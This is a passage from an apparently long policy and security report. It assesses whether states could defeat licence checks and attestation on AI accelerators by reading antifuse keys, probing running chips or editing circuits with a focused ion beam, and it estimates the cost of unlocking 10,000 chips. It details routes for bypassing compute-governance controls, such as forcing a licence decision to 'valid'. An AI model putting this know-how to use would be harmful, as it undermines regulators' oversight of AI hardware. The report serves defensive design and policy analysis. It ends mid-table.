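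A FIB costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy and tens of thousands a year to run, but an attacker can rent one. The University of Washington charges commercial users $200 an hour for the machine and $165 an hour for staff assistance. Even 16 hours with help would cost $5,840. Zonenberg and colleagues put the cost at "a few k$" in their conference slides.

The older way to see a puncture was to cut a thin slice through the cell and examine it in a transmission electron microscope, which passes electrons through the sample and can resolve far smaller details. A commercial laboratory quoted IOActive slightly over $3,000 per slice, and each slice takes roughly a day. A slice may contain several neighbouring bits, but at one bit per slice a 256-bit key would cost about $770,000. Zonenberg and colleagues put the total at more than half a million dollars, which makes voltage contrast roughly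 a hundred times cheaper.

That comparison makes antifuses look more secure than they were before 2025, because an attacker could already touch each cell with a very fine needle and measure its resistance. Zonenberg and colleagues say this always works if the needle is precise enough, and that it costs far less than slicing when the attacker wants a short key at a known position. It is too slow for copying a whole memory. Voltage contrast helps most there, because an attacker can scan everything and see which rows contain data.

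The work still takes practice. In one early trial, a different way of preparing the surface set every antifuse in the array to 1, which erased the data. Such an accident would end an attempt to read one particular chip's key, but an attacker who can use any chip of that model can open another.

Designers can make the simple attack fail without changing the chip by storing the opposite of each key bit in the neighbouring cell. One cell in every pair is then programmed, so every contact looks bright. To get around this, the attacker would have to disable one row of each pair before imaging the other. IOActive expects that a FIB could do it, but its first experiment failed, and by August 2025 the team hadn't tried again. Designers can make the attack more laborious by scattering the data across the whole memory and computing the key from all of it. The attacker would then have to treat almost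 every row separately, more than 2,000 of them on this chip. This seems worth doing because it requires little more than memory space, although the cells would still be readable with the extra labour.

### From 40 nm to FinFETs

IOActive's *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (January 2025) stated that the company hadn't tested the technique on other vendors' memories or at other nodes. IOActive expected the attack to apply broadly, and thought it "highly likely" that every product using the same family of memories at the same 40 nm node was vulnerable. No one appears to have published a successful readout from a FinFET chip since then.

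The product line extends to the nodes that accelerators use. Synopsys says that its antifuse memory works in silicon on TSMC's N5 process, a 5 nm-class node, and lists encryption keys among the things customers can store in it. Designers can therefore move to FinFETs without giving up antifuses, though this doesn't establish which memory any given accelerator contains.

A FinFET version would probably be harder to read. The lowest wiring layers are thinner, so the attacker has less margin when stopping at the contacts, and the contacts are smaller and closer together. But the whole antifuse array on the RP2350 covers only 0.078 mm², so an attacker has to keep a much smaller area flat than someone imaging a whole die. The two states also still differ electrically. It would be unwise to design a licence scheme on the assumption that a state laboratory can't read antifuses at 5 nm, given that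 a small commercial team read them at 40 nm.

Synopsys now takes much the same view of unencrypted antifuses. In *The Competitive Advantage of SRAM PUF Technology*, an article on the company's site, Schrijen and van der Leest (2025) accept that IOActive's attack shows the danger of storing sensitive data unencrypted. In *Strengthening Silicon-Level Security with the Synopsys Secure Storage Solution for OTP IP*, Balachandran (2026) calls antifuse storage insufficient without further safeguards and presents a replacement whose intended uses include AI accelerators.

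The replacement encrypts everything in the antifuses with a key that the chip never stores. The chip derives this key from a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny accidental differences between chips. In an SRAM PUF, each memory cell settles to 0 or 1 at power-up, and most cells usually settle to the same value. The chip reads the pattern, corrects the few cells that came up differently, and derives the same key at every start. An SRAM PUF needs only standard digital components, according to Schrijen and van der Leest, so a logic-only feature could include one. An attacker who images the antifuses of a dead chip would get only ciphertext.

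Synopsys sells the product, and neither article reports an outside attempt to break it. The design still exposes the key while the chip is running, because the chip has to rebuild the key at every start and then holds it in registers and on wires.

IOActive proposed a simpler kind of encryption, with the key built into ordinary logic among millions of other gates. Schrijen and van der Leest object that such a key is the same in every chip, so an attacker can recover it by reverse engineering a few samples. If the attacker is a state, their objection outweighs the difficulty of finding the circuit, because the state does that large job once per model and every chip's antifuses are then readable again. Zonenberg and colleagues themselves consider it more effective to avoid storing valuable, long-lived secrets at all, by using public-key methods or a different key in each device.

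### Probing a running chip

Microprobing reads or drives the signals on internal wires of a running chip. The attacker exposes a wire, places a fine needle on it and records the voltage. Encrypting stored data does not protect it from a needle placed after the decryption circuit, because the processor has to handle the data unencrypted.

Smartcards were the classic target. In 1999 Oliver Kömmerling and Markus Kuhn described how to expose a card's chip and tap its bus, the shared wires that carry data between processor and memory. Those chips had few wiring layers, wide wires and slow clocks, and the wiring faced upwards once the attacker had opened the card. An attacker with a few needles and a way to make the processor step through its memory could copy the contents as they crossed the bus.

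The best-known later example involved a trusted platform module, the security chip that stores keys in many personal computers. In February 2010 the American engineer Christopher Tarnovsky told the Black Hat security conference that he had tapped the internal bus of an Infineon chip of this type. The chip had a protective mesh and encrypted memory, and it met the commercial standard for tamper resistance. Tarnovsky worked on it alone for about six months, using a FIB to get past the mesh and reach wires that carried decrypted data.

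An accelerator is much harder to probe with needles, because its lowest wires are far narrower than an ordinary probe tip and lie beneath all the others. Needles fine enough for such wires exist, but engineers normally use them under an electron microscope on dies that no longer run as complete chips. A needle also adds electrical load, which can slow or corrupt a fast signal. An attacker can reduce this problem by choosing a slower wire, such as one that delivers a key from the fuse memory at start-up, but must still reach that wire.

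The face-down mounting makes this harder, because lifting the die to reach its wires also cuts off its power. The attacker therefore has to use FIB to cut an opening through the back of the die, past the transistors. *SALSy* (2023), a paper on designing layouts that resist attack, describes backside probing as more invasive and destructive than probing from the front.

Light gets through the back of a chip far more easily than through the front. Silicon is fairly transparent to infrared, so an attacker can focus a beam on a transistor from behind and detect changes in the reflected light as the transistor's voltage changes. This technique, called optical probing, needs no contact with any wire. Rahman and colleagues expect it to expose the keys of locked logic. They consider a face-down die the more convenient target because the attacker only has to remove the heat sink.

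Researchers have done this on real products. *The Unpatchable Silicon* describes a 2017 attack that used expensive optical probing equipment to defeat the encryption of a Kintex-7, a 28 nm programmable chip made by Xilinx. *Chypnosis* (2025) describes an attack on stored values that involves lowering the chip's supply voltage. One of its targets was also a Kintex-7, chosen partly because the chip is mounted face-down, which allows access from the back.

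Both results are from 28 nm chips, and smaller transistors should make the measurement harder. An infrared spot is at least a couple of hundred nanometres wide, so at a 5 nm-class node it covers several neighbouring circuits, and the attacker has to separate their signals. This is somewhat easier for keys, because a chip loads the same key at every start, so the attacker can restart it thousands of times and average the measurements. No public result shows whether this is enough on a modern accelerator.

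### What a stolen key is worth

Reading the antifuses gives the attacker a key but leaves the chip unusable. How he can use the key depends on its purpose and on whether other chips hold the same one.

| Value on the chip | What an owner gains by destroying one chip to read it |
|---|---|
| Regulator's public key | Nothing, because it was never secret |
| Licence secret shared by all chips | Valid licences for every chip |
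| Licence secret unique to the chip | Licences for a chip that no longer works |
| Firmware decryption key shared by all chips | Readable firmware for the whole model |
| Attestation key shared by all chips | False statements in any chip's name |
| Attestation key unique to the chip | False statements in the dead chip's name |

IOActive makes the same distinction for ordinary products, seeing a substantial additional risk where devices share a secret but no significant one where each device has its own. If every accelerator of a model shared a licence secret, one chip and a few thousand dollars of FIB time might be enough to license them all permanently, and the other chips would show no sign of tampering.

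A licence check that uses a public key avoids this, and the RP2350 illustrates the difference. Its antifuses hold a fingerprint, or hash, of the public key that the chip uses to check firmware signatures, and may also hold a secret key for decrypting the firmware. IOActive's attack exposes the decryption key. But reading the hash doesn't help anyone sign new firmware, so the attack doesn't defeat the signature check, as Zonenberg and colleagues stress.

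An owner also cannot easily replace the regulator's public key with his own if the chip stores a hash of the regulator's key in antifuses. An antifuse bit can be changed from 0 to 1 but not back, so the hash of his own key would need a 1 everywhere the stored hash has one. A typical 256-bit hash has about 128 ones, and the hash of a random key would match them all with a probability of about one in 2<sup>128</sup>. This protection holds only if the rest of the circuit works as designed, because an owner who can rewire the chip may not need to change the stored hash.

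A shared decryption key is less dangerous than a shared licence secret, but if a check runs in firmware, the key lets the owner read the code and look for flaws. Manufacturers could give each device its own decryption key, but they would then have to prepare firmware separately for each one. They could also leave the firmware unencrypted and make sure the check is sound even when everyone can read it.

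Attestation can't rely on a public key alone, as a licence check can, because to prove its identity remotely a chip needs a secret that an impostor lacks. Giving every chip its own key limits the damage if one key is extracted. To forge statements for 10,000 chips by imaging their antifuses, an owner would have to destroy all 10,000, leaving none of them to run.

A single dead chip's key still has some uses. An owner who destroyed the chip in a laboratory can use the key to hide the loss and appear to have a full inventory. The owner could also run unapproved code on an unmonitored machine and sign the report with the key, misleading anyone who accepts a signature from any genuine chip as proof that approved code ran on approved hardware. A regulator can reduce this risk by treating each identity as one physical chip and investigating any identity that appears in two places or is used to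 report more work than one chip could do. An inspector who asks to see the chip will quickly discover that it is gone.

Optical probing is harder but would be more dangerous here, because the chip can survive it. An owner who reads the attestation key from a live accelerator can have an ordinary computer report that the accelerator is idle when it is training a model. He would still have to repeat the measurement on every chip and get past the licence check, which would otherwise halt the accelerator. The copied key does not help with that check. Only a valid licence, a flaw in the firmware or a change to the chip's circuits will get past it.

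## Editing the circuit with a focused ion beam

An owner without a valid licence may be able to use circuit edit to make the chip behave as if the licence were valid. Circuit edit means cutting or joining wires in a finished chip with a focused ion beam (FIB) so that the chip still works but behaves differently. Chip companies have edited their own prototypes this way since the 1980s, so the method and the instruments already exist. An accelerator's owner would have to use them without the manufacturer's layout files, and the chip would have to run at full load afterwards.

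### How engineers repair a prototype

Intel demonstrated its new i486 processor at the COMDEX trade show in April 1989. Every i486 on stage had been repaired by hand, according to *Focused Ion Beam Circuit Edit*, a short history published in 2011 by Livengood, Tan and other Intel engineers. The processors didn't work at all until Intel's staff used a focused ion beam (FIB) to cut an aluminium wire and lay down a tungsten connection 400 micrometres long.

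Companies still edit chips for the same reason. New designs often contain mistakes, and fixing them ordinarily means making new masks, the patterned plates that the factory prints circuits from. David Akerson of the instrument maker Thermo Fisher says that a full set costs millions of dollars and that new samples take six to eight weeks (Wong 2022, *Circuit Editing Evolves to Meet Semiconductor Needs*). An edited chip lets engineers test a correction before they pay for masks.

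Engineers first search the layout files for a place where they can reach the wire without cutting through anything important, and they consider whether the change would slow nearby signals. They then thin the silicon over that place from the back of the chip. An infrared camera shows the larger features of the circuit through the thinned silicon, and the operator lines these up with the layout to position the beam.

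The beam digs a narrow hole down to the wire, using a gas that speeds up the removal of particular materials. The operator cuts the wire by milling through it. To make a connection, the operator supplies a different gas, which breaks down where the beam strikes and leaves metal behind. The operator covers any exposed parts with an insulator, and a tester then checks that the chip performs its new function and still performs all its old ones.

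Circuit editing depends heavily on the operator's skill. EAG (2020), a commercial testing laboratory, singles out the ability to tell when the beam has gone through the right layer, because the instruments are not fully automatic. The operator has to stop the beam after it cuts the wire but before it damages whatever lies below. *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit* (Akerson, 2023) warns newcomers that even experts don't succeed every time, but it gives no success rate.

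An attacker would have to plan the edit from a layout recovered by imaging, which shows where the wires are but reveals less about how much delay each signal can tolerate. At a 2024 meeting of FIB users, one speaker proposed an AI tool that would plan edits and simulate their effects. The trade magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2025) reports that the discussion suggested the tool would need sensitive design data and so might be feasible only inside design houses.

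An attacker with hundreds of identical chips can practise the edit on some of them. Repeating an edit on more chips is already a normal use of the technique, and Thermo Fisher's *Semiconductor Advancement and Time-To-Market Enhanced with New Circuit Edit Solution* describes doing this with successful fixes for software teams, testers and even customers.

### What an edit could do to a licence check

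The table lists the parts of an offline licensing scheme and the effect of changing each one. These effects apply if each part is a single circuit with no backup.

| What the edit changes | What the owner gains | What still limits him |
|---|---|---|
| The licence decision, fixed at "valid" | The chip accepts anything as a licence | Nothing in the scheme itself |
| The halt signal, fixed at "run" | The chip keeps working when its allowance is gone | A separate check at start-up, if there is one |
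| The usage meter, frozen | One licence lasts as long as the power stays on | A restart forfeits the allowance |
| The record of used licences, frozen | The same licence works after every restart | The allowance still runs down between restarts |
| The firmware check, fixed at "genuine" | The chip loads firmware with no licence check | He has to write or alter the firmware |
| The regulator's public key, replaced with his own | He can sign his own licences | A 256-bit key needs about 128 changes |

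The first row is the weak case. A signature check may use thousands of gates and mathematics that no state can break, but its output is one bit, valid or invalid. If a single wire carries that bit to the rest of the chip, an attacker who controls the wire can bypass the check, and a stronger signature scheme would not slow the attack.

A fixed signal is also the easiest kind to supply electrically. The metal that a FIB deposits conducts worse than the chip's own copper, so a repaired wire is slower than the original. The delay can ruin a signal that has to switch billions of times a second, but it doesn't affect one that never changes.

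The firmware scheme that Petrie proposed in 2024 has no dedicated wire for the licence decision, because the decision is a value inside a running program. The attacker would do better to edit the circuit that accepts or rejects firmware, if its output is also a single signal, and then load firmware without the licence check.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, suggests building the check so that no single edit can defeat it, for instance by keeping the allowance in several counters. He would also put the security transistors right beside the circuits they control, so that a slip of the beam damages something the chip needs. His main proposal is to put thousands of complete checks on each chip, which would multiply the number of edits an attacker has to make.

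Remote attestation might not reveal an edit. The chip keeps its private key and may still run approved firmware, so it can sign an accurate statement about that firmware even though a cut wire lets it run without a licence. A regulator has a better chance of noticing if the chip also reports which licences it has used, because an owner who no longer needs licences would have to keep buying them to avoid suspicion.

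### Access from the front and the back

The engineers who repaired the i486 could work from the front because the chip had few layers of wiring. An accelerator has more than a dozen, and the wide power wires near the top cover much of what is below them. By 2011 Livengood and colleagues considered it virtually impossible to reach transistor signals from the front of a chip with ten or more metal layers. An accelerator's die is also mounted face down, so working from the front means lifting it off its power connections.

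The beam can reach the circuit much more easily from the back of the chip. On most chips, it passes through only silicon until it gets close to the transistors, and it avoids the protective mesh that some security chips have over the front of the die. Instrument makers introduced the first FIB for face-down chips in 1996.

The work is difficult at the bottom of the hole because the lowest wires lie just beyond the transistors, so the beam has to pass through the insulation between transistors without hitting one. For chips at the 32 and 22 nm nodes, Livengood and colleagues describe targets 300 to 600 nm below the surface of the thinned silicon and say the beam has to stop within 20 nm of the intended depth.

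The gaps have shrunk since then. *Circuit Edit Geometric Trends*, from 2013, used layout data from four processes between 180 and 28 nm to measure how much room designs leave for an edit. It identified the hardest edits by considering the length of the trench in the silicon together with the length of the hole beneath it. However, an attacker needs only one usable gap anywhere along the wire, so a decision signal that runs for several millimetres gives him many more places to look than one that runs for a few micrometres.

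### Gallium, neon and helium

Most FIB instruments use gallium ions. Neon and helium instruments draw their ions from a needle with a three-atom tip. The spot sizes below come from *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (Höflich, Hobler and colleagues, 2023) and are the width of the beam at half its peak strength.

| Ion | Smallest spot | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 2 to 2.8 nm | Removes material quickly, and many laboratories have it | Leaves gallium in the chip and damages nearby material |
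| Neon | 4 nm | Cuts very narrow holes | Slower, with a less steady beam |
| Helium | 0.5 nm | Has the finest spot | Removes little material and damages what lies deep below |

An ion beam can cut a hole wider than its spot because the beam has faint edges, the ions scatter sideways once they enter the material, and the debris has to escape from a hole much deeper than it is wide. The narrowest deep trenches cut with neon that Höflich and colleagues report were 14 nm wide, more than three times the width of the spot.

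Damage below the hole matters as much as the hole's width. Gallium ions at ordinary energies stop within a few tens of nanometres, while helium ions can travel several hundred. If a trench ends just short of the transistors, helium ions may pass through them. Höflich and colleagues note that both helium and neon can create gas bubbles and defects far below the surface being milled. They also report tests in which neon did no more damage than gallium, as measured by the speed of ring oscillators, which are small loops of gates that slow down when their transistors are damaged.

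Lowering the beam energy keeps the ions near the surface but widens the spot, because the lenses focus lower-energy ions less well. An operator working near FinFETs therefore has to trade off sharp imaging and cutting against damage to the transistors. A helium beam has a half-nanometre spot but faces the same trade-off, and it cuts very slowly, so it is a better candidate for finishing an edit than for doing all of it.

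### Keeping the chip alive

Unlike an antifuse readout, a circuit edit is useful only if the chip still works afterwards. An engineer editing prototypes can often test them at a low clock speed and may need only a few out of ten to work, whereas an attacker wants an accelerator that runs at close to full speed for months.

Ions and stray charge can change how transistors near the cut behave, even when every wire is in the right place. At the 2024 users' meeting, Livengood stressed that laboratories should tell the people who receive edited chips how the edit has changed their electrical properties. An attacker could lose some performance by lowering the clock speed to compensate for a slow path, but that won't help with a transistor that leaks or has failed.

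Thinning only a small area of the die should cause little trouble with cooling. An H100 module can draw 700 watts, an average of 0.86 watts per square millimetre of die if the processor uses all of it. At that average, the circuits beneath a trench 0.1 mm on each side would produce less than a hundredth of a watt. The attacker could fill the trench and refit the heat sink. Thinning the whole die would be riskier, because thick silicon spreads heat away from busy circuits and keeps the die flat.

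The attacker may lose more chips to handling than to heat. He has to either put the whole circuit board in a vacuum chamber or take the package off the board and solder it back on, and either step can destroy a correctly edited chip.

### What laboratories have shown below 10 nm

The pitch, the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next, is a better guide to the difficulty of an edit than the name of the node. For the 22 nm node, where pitches were around 100 nm, Livengood and colleagues expected to need holes about 70 nm wide, or 70% of the pitch. The hole widths in the table are 70% of the approximate pitch of the tightest wiring at newer nodes. They are rough estimates, since the wiring at a given spot may leave room for a wider hole or for none.

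| Node | Tightest pitch | Hole width at 70% of the pitch | What the public evidence covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | About 40 nm | 28 nm | A backside edit with gallium |
| 5 nm | About 28 nm | 20 nm | Electrical probing of transistors in delayered samples |
| 3 nm | About 23 nm | 16 nm | Electrical probing of a chip |
| 2 nm | Varies with the power wiring | Varies | Fault-finding and access holes |

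Neon's 14 nm trenches would fit all three calculated widths, but with only 2 nm to spare at the 3 nm node. The beam also has to stay on target, and in 2011 Livengood and colleagues wanted to get its drift below 2 to 3 nm per minute. At that rate, the beam would drift the full width of a 15 nm wire in five to eight minutes unless the operator kept correcting its position.

The best evidence for the 7 nm node is *Electrical characterization of circuit edit workflow using high and low energy FIB*, a 2022 paper from the International Symposium for Testing and Failure Analysis (ISTFA), the field's main conference. The researchers used a low-energy gallium beam to approach the transistors from the back of the chip, covered the exposed area with a protective layer, and made the change with a sharper, high-energy gallium beam. Test devices showed only a minor shift in their electrical behaviour.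 The researchers then used the method for an edit on a 7 nm chip, but their summary does not give a success rate or the time the edit took.

Instrument makers make stronger claims with less documentation. Thermo Fisher promotes its Centrios HX for precise editing of "today's leading-edge devices", but doesn't specify a process node, a success rate or how long an edit takes. Haimson's talk *Low kV Backside Circuit Edit Workflow* describes joint work on advanced nodes by Thermo Fisher and Annapurna Labs, the Amazon subsidiary that designs the company's AI accelerators. The talk is promotional, but it indicates that a designer of AI chips considers backside editing worth the effort.

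Below 7 nm, public results show more about probing transistors than about editing circuits in a chip that must still work. At ISTFA's 2023 meeting, specialists showed clean electrical measurements from transistors in delayered 5 nm memory and reported success on a 3 nm chip. One engineer said that, with careful control of the beam, delayering 5 and 3 nm chips was not a significant challenge compared with 14 nm (Electronic Device Failure Analysis summarised the session). The measurements show that laboratories can find and contact a single transistor at these nodes, which an edit requires. But the samples didn't have to work as whole chips afterwards, and keeping the chip working is the hardest part of an edit.

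The conference's more recent programme, ASM International's *51st International Symposium for Testing and Failure Analysis* (2025), is little help. It contains many papers on finding faults, but a paper on circuit editing concerns package-level wiring. Companies have no reason to publish repairs to unreleased products, so the sparse record proves little. But outsiders still have no success rate for any of these four nodes, which a state would need to know before it set out to edit thousands of chips.

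### Power wiring on the back

Two changes at the newest nodes make the backside route harder. One is the gate-all-around transistor, in which the gate, which switches the current, wraps around the channel that carries it. More of these transistors fit in a given area, and Akerson told Wong that they are easier to damage during an edit. Editing them requires gentler beams, but the back of the die can remain accessible.

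Backside power delivery closes the route through the back of the chip. Until recently, power and signals shared the wiring on the front. With backside power, the factory bonds the front of the finished wafer to a second piece of silicon for support, grinds the original silicon from more than 700 micrometres down to between 1 and 3, and builds power wires on the newly exposed surface. Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers* reports that Intel has put its version into production with its 18A process and that Samsung plans to introduce one at 2 nm. Not every 2 nm-class chip has this obstacle, because TSMC's first gate-all-around process, N2, lacks backside power, which TSMC introduces later with A16. AI accelerators are likely to use backside power because they draw so much power. A TSMC paper at the VLSI Symposium (2026) presents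 A16 as a process for AI and high-performance computing.

In chips with backside power delivery, the metal on the back blocks the infrared light that FIB operators use to navigate, and an attacker who digs through it cuts the chip's power supply. Thermo Fisher says that thinning the back of such a chip would destroy its power connections. Electronics360's *Debugging backside power delivery* (2025) says only that the metal makes FIB edits more difficult.

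Backside power also turns the die over, so the power wires face the package's solder bumps and the supporting silicon faces the heat sink. An attacker who removes the heat sink and digs through the supporting silicon reaches the top layer of signal wiring first and the transistors last. The attacker faces the old frontside problem again, but no longer has to lift the die to reach the wiring.

Laboratories also have to work around the chip's metal layers. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* (2026), presented at ISTFA in October, describes a way to plan access holes from the front of the chip so that an electron beam can read the signals inside. Most high-performance chips will have more than ten metal layers on that side, with most short connections in the lowest layers, so few places offer a clear path. The method uses data from the chip's test circuits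 and simulations to choose among them. An attacker would have to rebuild that data from the netlist.

Backside power protects some wires better than others. A short wire between neighbouring gates will be in the lowest layers, beneath all the other wiring. A halt signal that has to cross the die will probably run through higher layers, where wires are wider and there is less to dig through. Moving the power wires to the back has also removed some of the wiring above it. A designer who wants to benefit from backside power should therefore keep the decision close to the circuits it controls. The wire pitch may not help the designer either. AnandTech's *Intel Details PowerVia Chipmaking Tech* reports that backside power let Intel widen the tightest pitch on a test chip from 30 to 36 nm.

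Other new methods find faults without making an edit. *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025) located a failing 2 nm circuit from the heat its transistors gave off, then removed the backside metal to inspect it. *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* (Senger, Posada and colleagues, 2025) describes a new sequence of probing and diagnosis at Intel. Intel had earlier tested its debugging methods by hiding deliberate errors in a chip, and its own validation team found them.

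X-rays can pass through the metal and disturb a circuit behind it. *X‑Ray Assisted Device Alteration for 3DIC with Gate‑All‑Around Transistors* (2026) used a beam about 1.6 micrometres wide to slow parts of an advanced chip and see when a fault responded. By moving the beam in small steps, the researchers traced the fault to a few specific cells. A spot that wide would cover about 200 transistors even at the H100's density. The beam can disturb a group of neighbouring transistors, which might interest someone trying to make a check misfire, but it can't disconnect one wire without affecting the next.

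These methods show that the newest chips can still be examined despite backside power. Manufacturers need access to the circuitry to debug their own products, and some are adding test access points. A state could use those too unless the manufacturer disables them before sale. For now, though, the publicly known replacements are much better at locating a fault than at changing a wire.

### Two claims about 5 nm-class chips

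Petrie and the founder of TamperSec, which develops tamper-protective enclosures for AI hardware, disagree about whether an attacker could edit today's accelerators. Petrie argues that AI accelerators use processes below 7 nm, whose features are too fine for most common FIB editing tools, such as gallium instruments, to resolve. TamperSec's founder argued in an online discussion that an attacker could still edit an H100 from the back. He put the limit at about 7 nm for gallium edits and 1 to 2 nm for helium edits.

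The founder has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since a chip that can't protect itself needs an enclosure. He also said the H100 uses a 3 nm process with a metal pitch of 24 nm, and he took its minimum feature size from an AI chatbot. The H100 actually uses a 5 nm-class process, which has wider spacing. His mistake understates his own case, because the real chip should be somewhat easier to edit than the one he described.

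An attacker needs a clean hole perhaps 20 nm wide that ends at the right depth and leaves the neighbouring transistors working. Both sides compare the wrong quantities. Even the H100's narrowest wires are several times wider than the best gallium beam spots, so spot size alone doesn't rule out an edit. The founder's figures look like spot sizes too, but a helium beam with a 1 nm spot can't reliably make a 1 nm edit at the bottom of a deep trench, and editing a chip at a 5 nm-class node doesn't require that precision.

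On that question, the evidence favours the founder's conclusion more than Petrie's. Researchers have edited a 7 nm chip through its back side with gallium, the ion in Petrie's example, and the step from 7 to 5 nm narrows the pitch by only about 30%. A state with good instruments, a recovered layout and a few hundred chips to practise on could plausibly make one such edit on an H100, though no public result shows that it could do so reliably. Petrie's argument doesn't depend only on resolution, since his design would require an attacker to make thousands of edits on every chip.

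The founder expected backside power to make the attack harder within two to six years. He called an edit to the H100's logic the most advanced invasive attack he could think of, and thought reading out a key would be simpler. That ranking holds for attestation, but a licence check that stores only a public key has no secret to read, so an attacker with no software flaw to exploit would have to edit the logic.

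## The cost of unlocking one chip and ten thousand

O'Gara and colleagues define tamper-resistant measures as those that push the cost of tampering beyond the budgets of some but not all attackers. Calling a licence check tamper-resistant therefore means little without specifying the attacker and the cost of tampering. A state that wants to train a large model needs thousands of unlocked accelerators, and nobody appears to have published a measured price for editing even one. But we can estimate the parts of that cost and see which of them matter.

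### The parts of the bill

Suppose an attacker wants N working, unlocked chips. The total cost is:

A + N × (P + B + R) ÷ Y + N × V × (1 − Y) ÷ Y

A is the one-time cost of analysing the design and developing the edit. P, B and R are the costs per chip of preparation, beam time and reassembly, which includes testing. Y is the yield, the share of chips that still work at full load after the edit. The second term is divided by Y because the attacker also pays for work on the chips that fail. At a yield of 50%, he has to edit two chips for each one that works. The third term is the value of the chips he ruins, where V is the price of one chip.

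There is little public evidence on the one-time cost. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal to build an AI model's weights permanently into a chip, estimates that reverse engineering such a chip would cost at least $50,000. It estimates that the equipment costs $500,000 to $2 million to buy or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent, so $50,000 pays for five to ten days. An accelerator would take much longer, and four months of imaging at the same rental rates would cost $600,000 to $1.2 million.

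Engineers would probably cost more than microscopes. A team of 25, each paid $200,000 a year, would cost $10 million over two years. The attacker also needs chips to practise on. Buyers have generally paid $25,000 to $40,000 for an H100, so 300 of them at $30,000 each would cost $9 million. That brings the one-time cost to about $20 million. The team size is a guess, but it has little effect on the cost per chip in a large campaign. If the one-time cost were $40 million instead, unlocking 10,000 chips would cost only $2,000 more per chip.

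### One edit on each chip

If one edit defeats a chip's licence check, takes an hour under the beam and always succeeds, unlocking 10,000 chips would take 10,000 beam hours. One instrument running 6,000 hours a year, or about 16 hours a day, would take 1.7 years. Ten instruments would take two months.

At the University of Washington's rates, an hour on a FIB with staff assistance costs $365. A state would spend less by buying its own. An instrument that costs $500,000, lasts five years and needs $50,000 a year to run works out at $25 an hour. TamperSec's founder, who posts as jonathan h, puts helium edits at three to five times the cost of gallium ones. Even then, an hour on the machine would cost less than an hour of the technician's time.

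The work before and after the edit takes longer than the edit itself. If preparation takes eight hours and reassembly and testing take four, 10,000 chips would need 120,000 hours of labour, or about 60 technicians for a year. At the university's staff rate of $165 an hour, labour costs $1,980 a chip. One hour of assisted beam time brings the total to $2,345 per attempt, whether or not the chip survives.

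The table gives the total cost of 10,000 working chips, including the $20 million for analysis and $30,000 for every chip that dies.

| Preparation per chip | 90% of chips survive | 50% survive | 10% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $67 million | $344 million | $2.8 billion |
| 8 hours | $79 million | $367 million | $3.0 billion |
| 40 hours | $138 million | $473 million | $3.5 billion |

Preparation time affects the total cost much less than yield does. At a yield of 50%, raising preparation time from one hour to a full working week increases the total by less than 40%. But if the yield falls from 90% to 10%, the total rises at least 25-fold, mostly because more chips are destroyed. With eight hours of preparation and a yield of 50%, for example, the total is $367 million, of which $300 million is for 10,000 ruined accelerators. The laboratory work costs more than the ruined chips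 only when the yield is above about 92%.

A slower edit would make little difference. Ten hours under the beam instead of one would add about $3,300 to each attempt at rental rates, although the attacker would need ten times as many instruments to finish on schedule. Needing several edits per chip would be worse for the attacker, because each one is another chance to ruin the chip.

The first unlocked chip costs about $20 million, nearly all of it for analysis. With a 90% yield and eight hours of preparation, each further chip costs about $6,000, so the average over 10,000 chips is about $8,000. A regulator who knew only the cost of the first chip would greatly overestimate the cost of unlocking the rest.

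Buying 10,000 accelerators at $30,000 each costs $300 million. If preparation takes eight hours, unlocking a chip is cheaper than buying another whenever the yield exceeds about 56%. But a state may be unable to buy chips without a licence check, in which case it could reasonably pay more than the purchase price to unlock one.

Governments already spend far more than this on semiconductors. China set up the third phase of its national chip fund in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. The most expensive case in the table would take about 7% of that. At a yield of 10%, however, producing 10,000 unlocked accelerators would require 100,000 locked ones. If export controls limit how many chips the state can get, supply may become the constraint long before money does.

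So the answer depends mainly on the yield, which should improve with practice but for which no public figure exists.

### The published estimates

Asked about editing all the chips in a data centre, the TamperSec founder estimated that each chip would probably cost less than $1,000 to edit. He assumed $100 to $350 an hour for the FIB, less than an hour for the edit and about a day of preparation.

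The estimate of one day for preparation comes from IOActive's antifuse paper, but Zonenberg and colleagues spent that day preparing a die for a readout that destroyed it. They write in their white paper that they didn't need to worry about scratches or other damage elsewhere on the die. An attacker editing an accelerator has to keep everything else working. He saves time by not having to strip away the wiring as they did, but he has to thin the silicon without harming the chip and later put the module back into service, so one day could be too long or too short.

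When another participant pointed out that IOActive had read a memory rather than modified a circuit, the founder agreed but stood by his estimate because both jobs use the same kind of machine. The shared equipment supports his hourly rate but not his figure for preparation time, which accounts for most of the labour.

The figure is also low for the prices he quotes. Eight hours of preparation at $165 an hour for staff costs $1,320 before the edit begins. To stay under $1,000 with an hour of assisted beam time, the attacker would have to pay less than about $80 an hour for preparation. A state using its own technicians could keep to that rate. But the estimate leaves out reassembly, failed edits, dead chips and the cost of finding the right wire, so it is closer to the cost of the laboratory session than to the full cost of an unlocked accelerator.

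By May 2025, the founder had said he was mentoring a project to calculate better figures for specific attacks, with results due in two to three months. No such study appears to have come out by late 2026. Even a rough measurement of yield on a recent chip would narrow the range more than further argument about rental rates.

Other estimates give the price of access to the equipment. *Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump* (2017) says that many universities rent out FIBs from $50, but that using one takes a lot of training and expertise. *Security Highlight*, an article by the American test equipment maker Keysight, gives $400 to $600 an hour for a FIB with an operator and says the antifuse readout takes several days per chip. Three eight-hour days at that rate would cost $9,600 to $14,400, but the attacker needs the FIB for only a few hours, so the true cost should be much lower.

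Ansari reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to the TamperSec founder. His paper sorts attackers into three tiers and sets a different goal for defending against each.

| Attacker | Attacks Ansari considers realistic | What protection should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding licence fees or reporting rules | Altered firmware, disguised workloads and flaws in the licence check | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
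| Well-funded groups outside government, working in permissive countries | Secrets inferred from power use, voltage glitches and selective physical attacks | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
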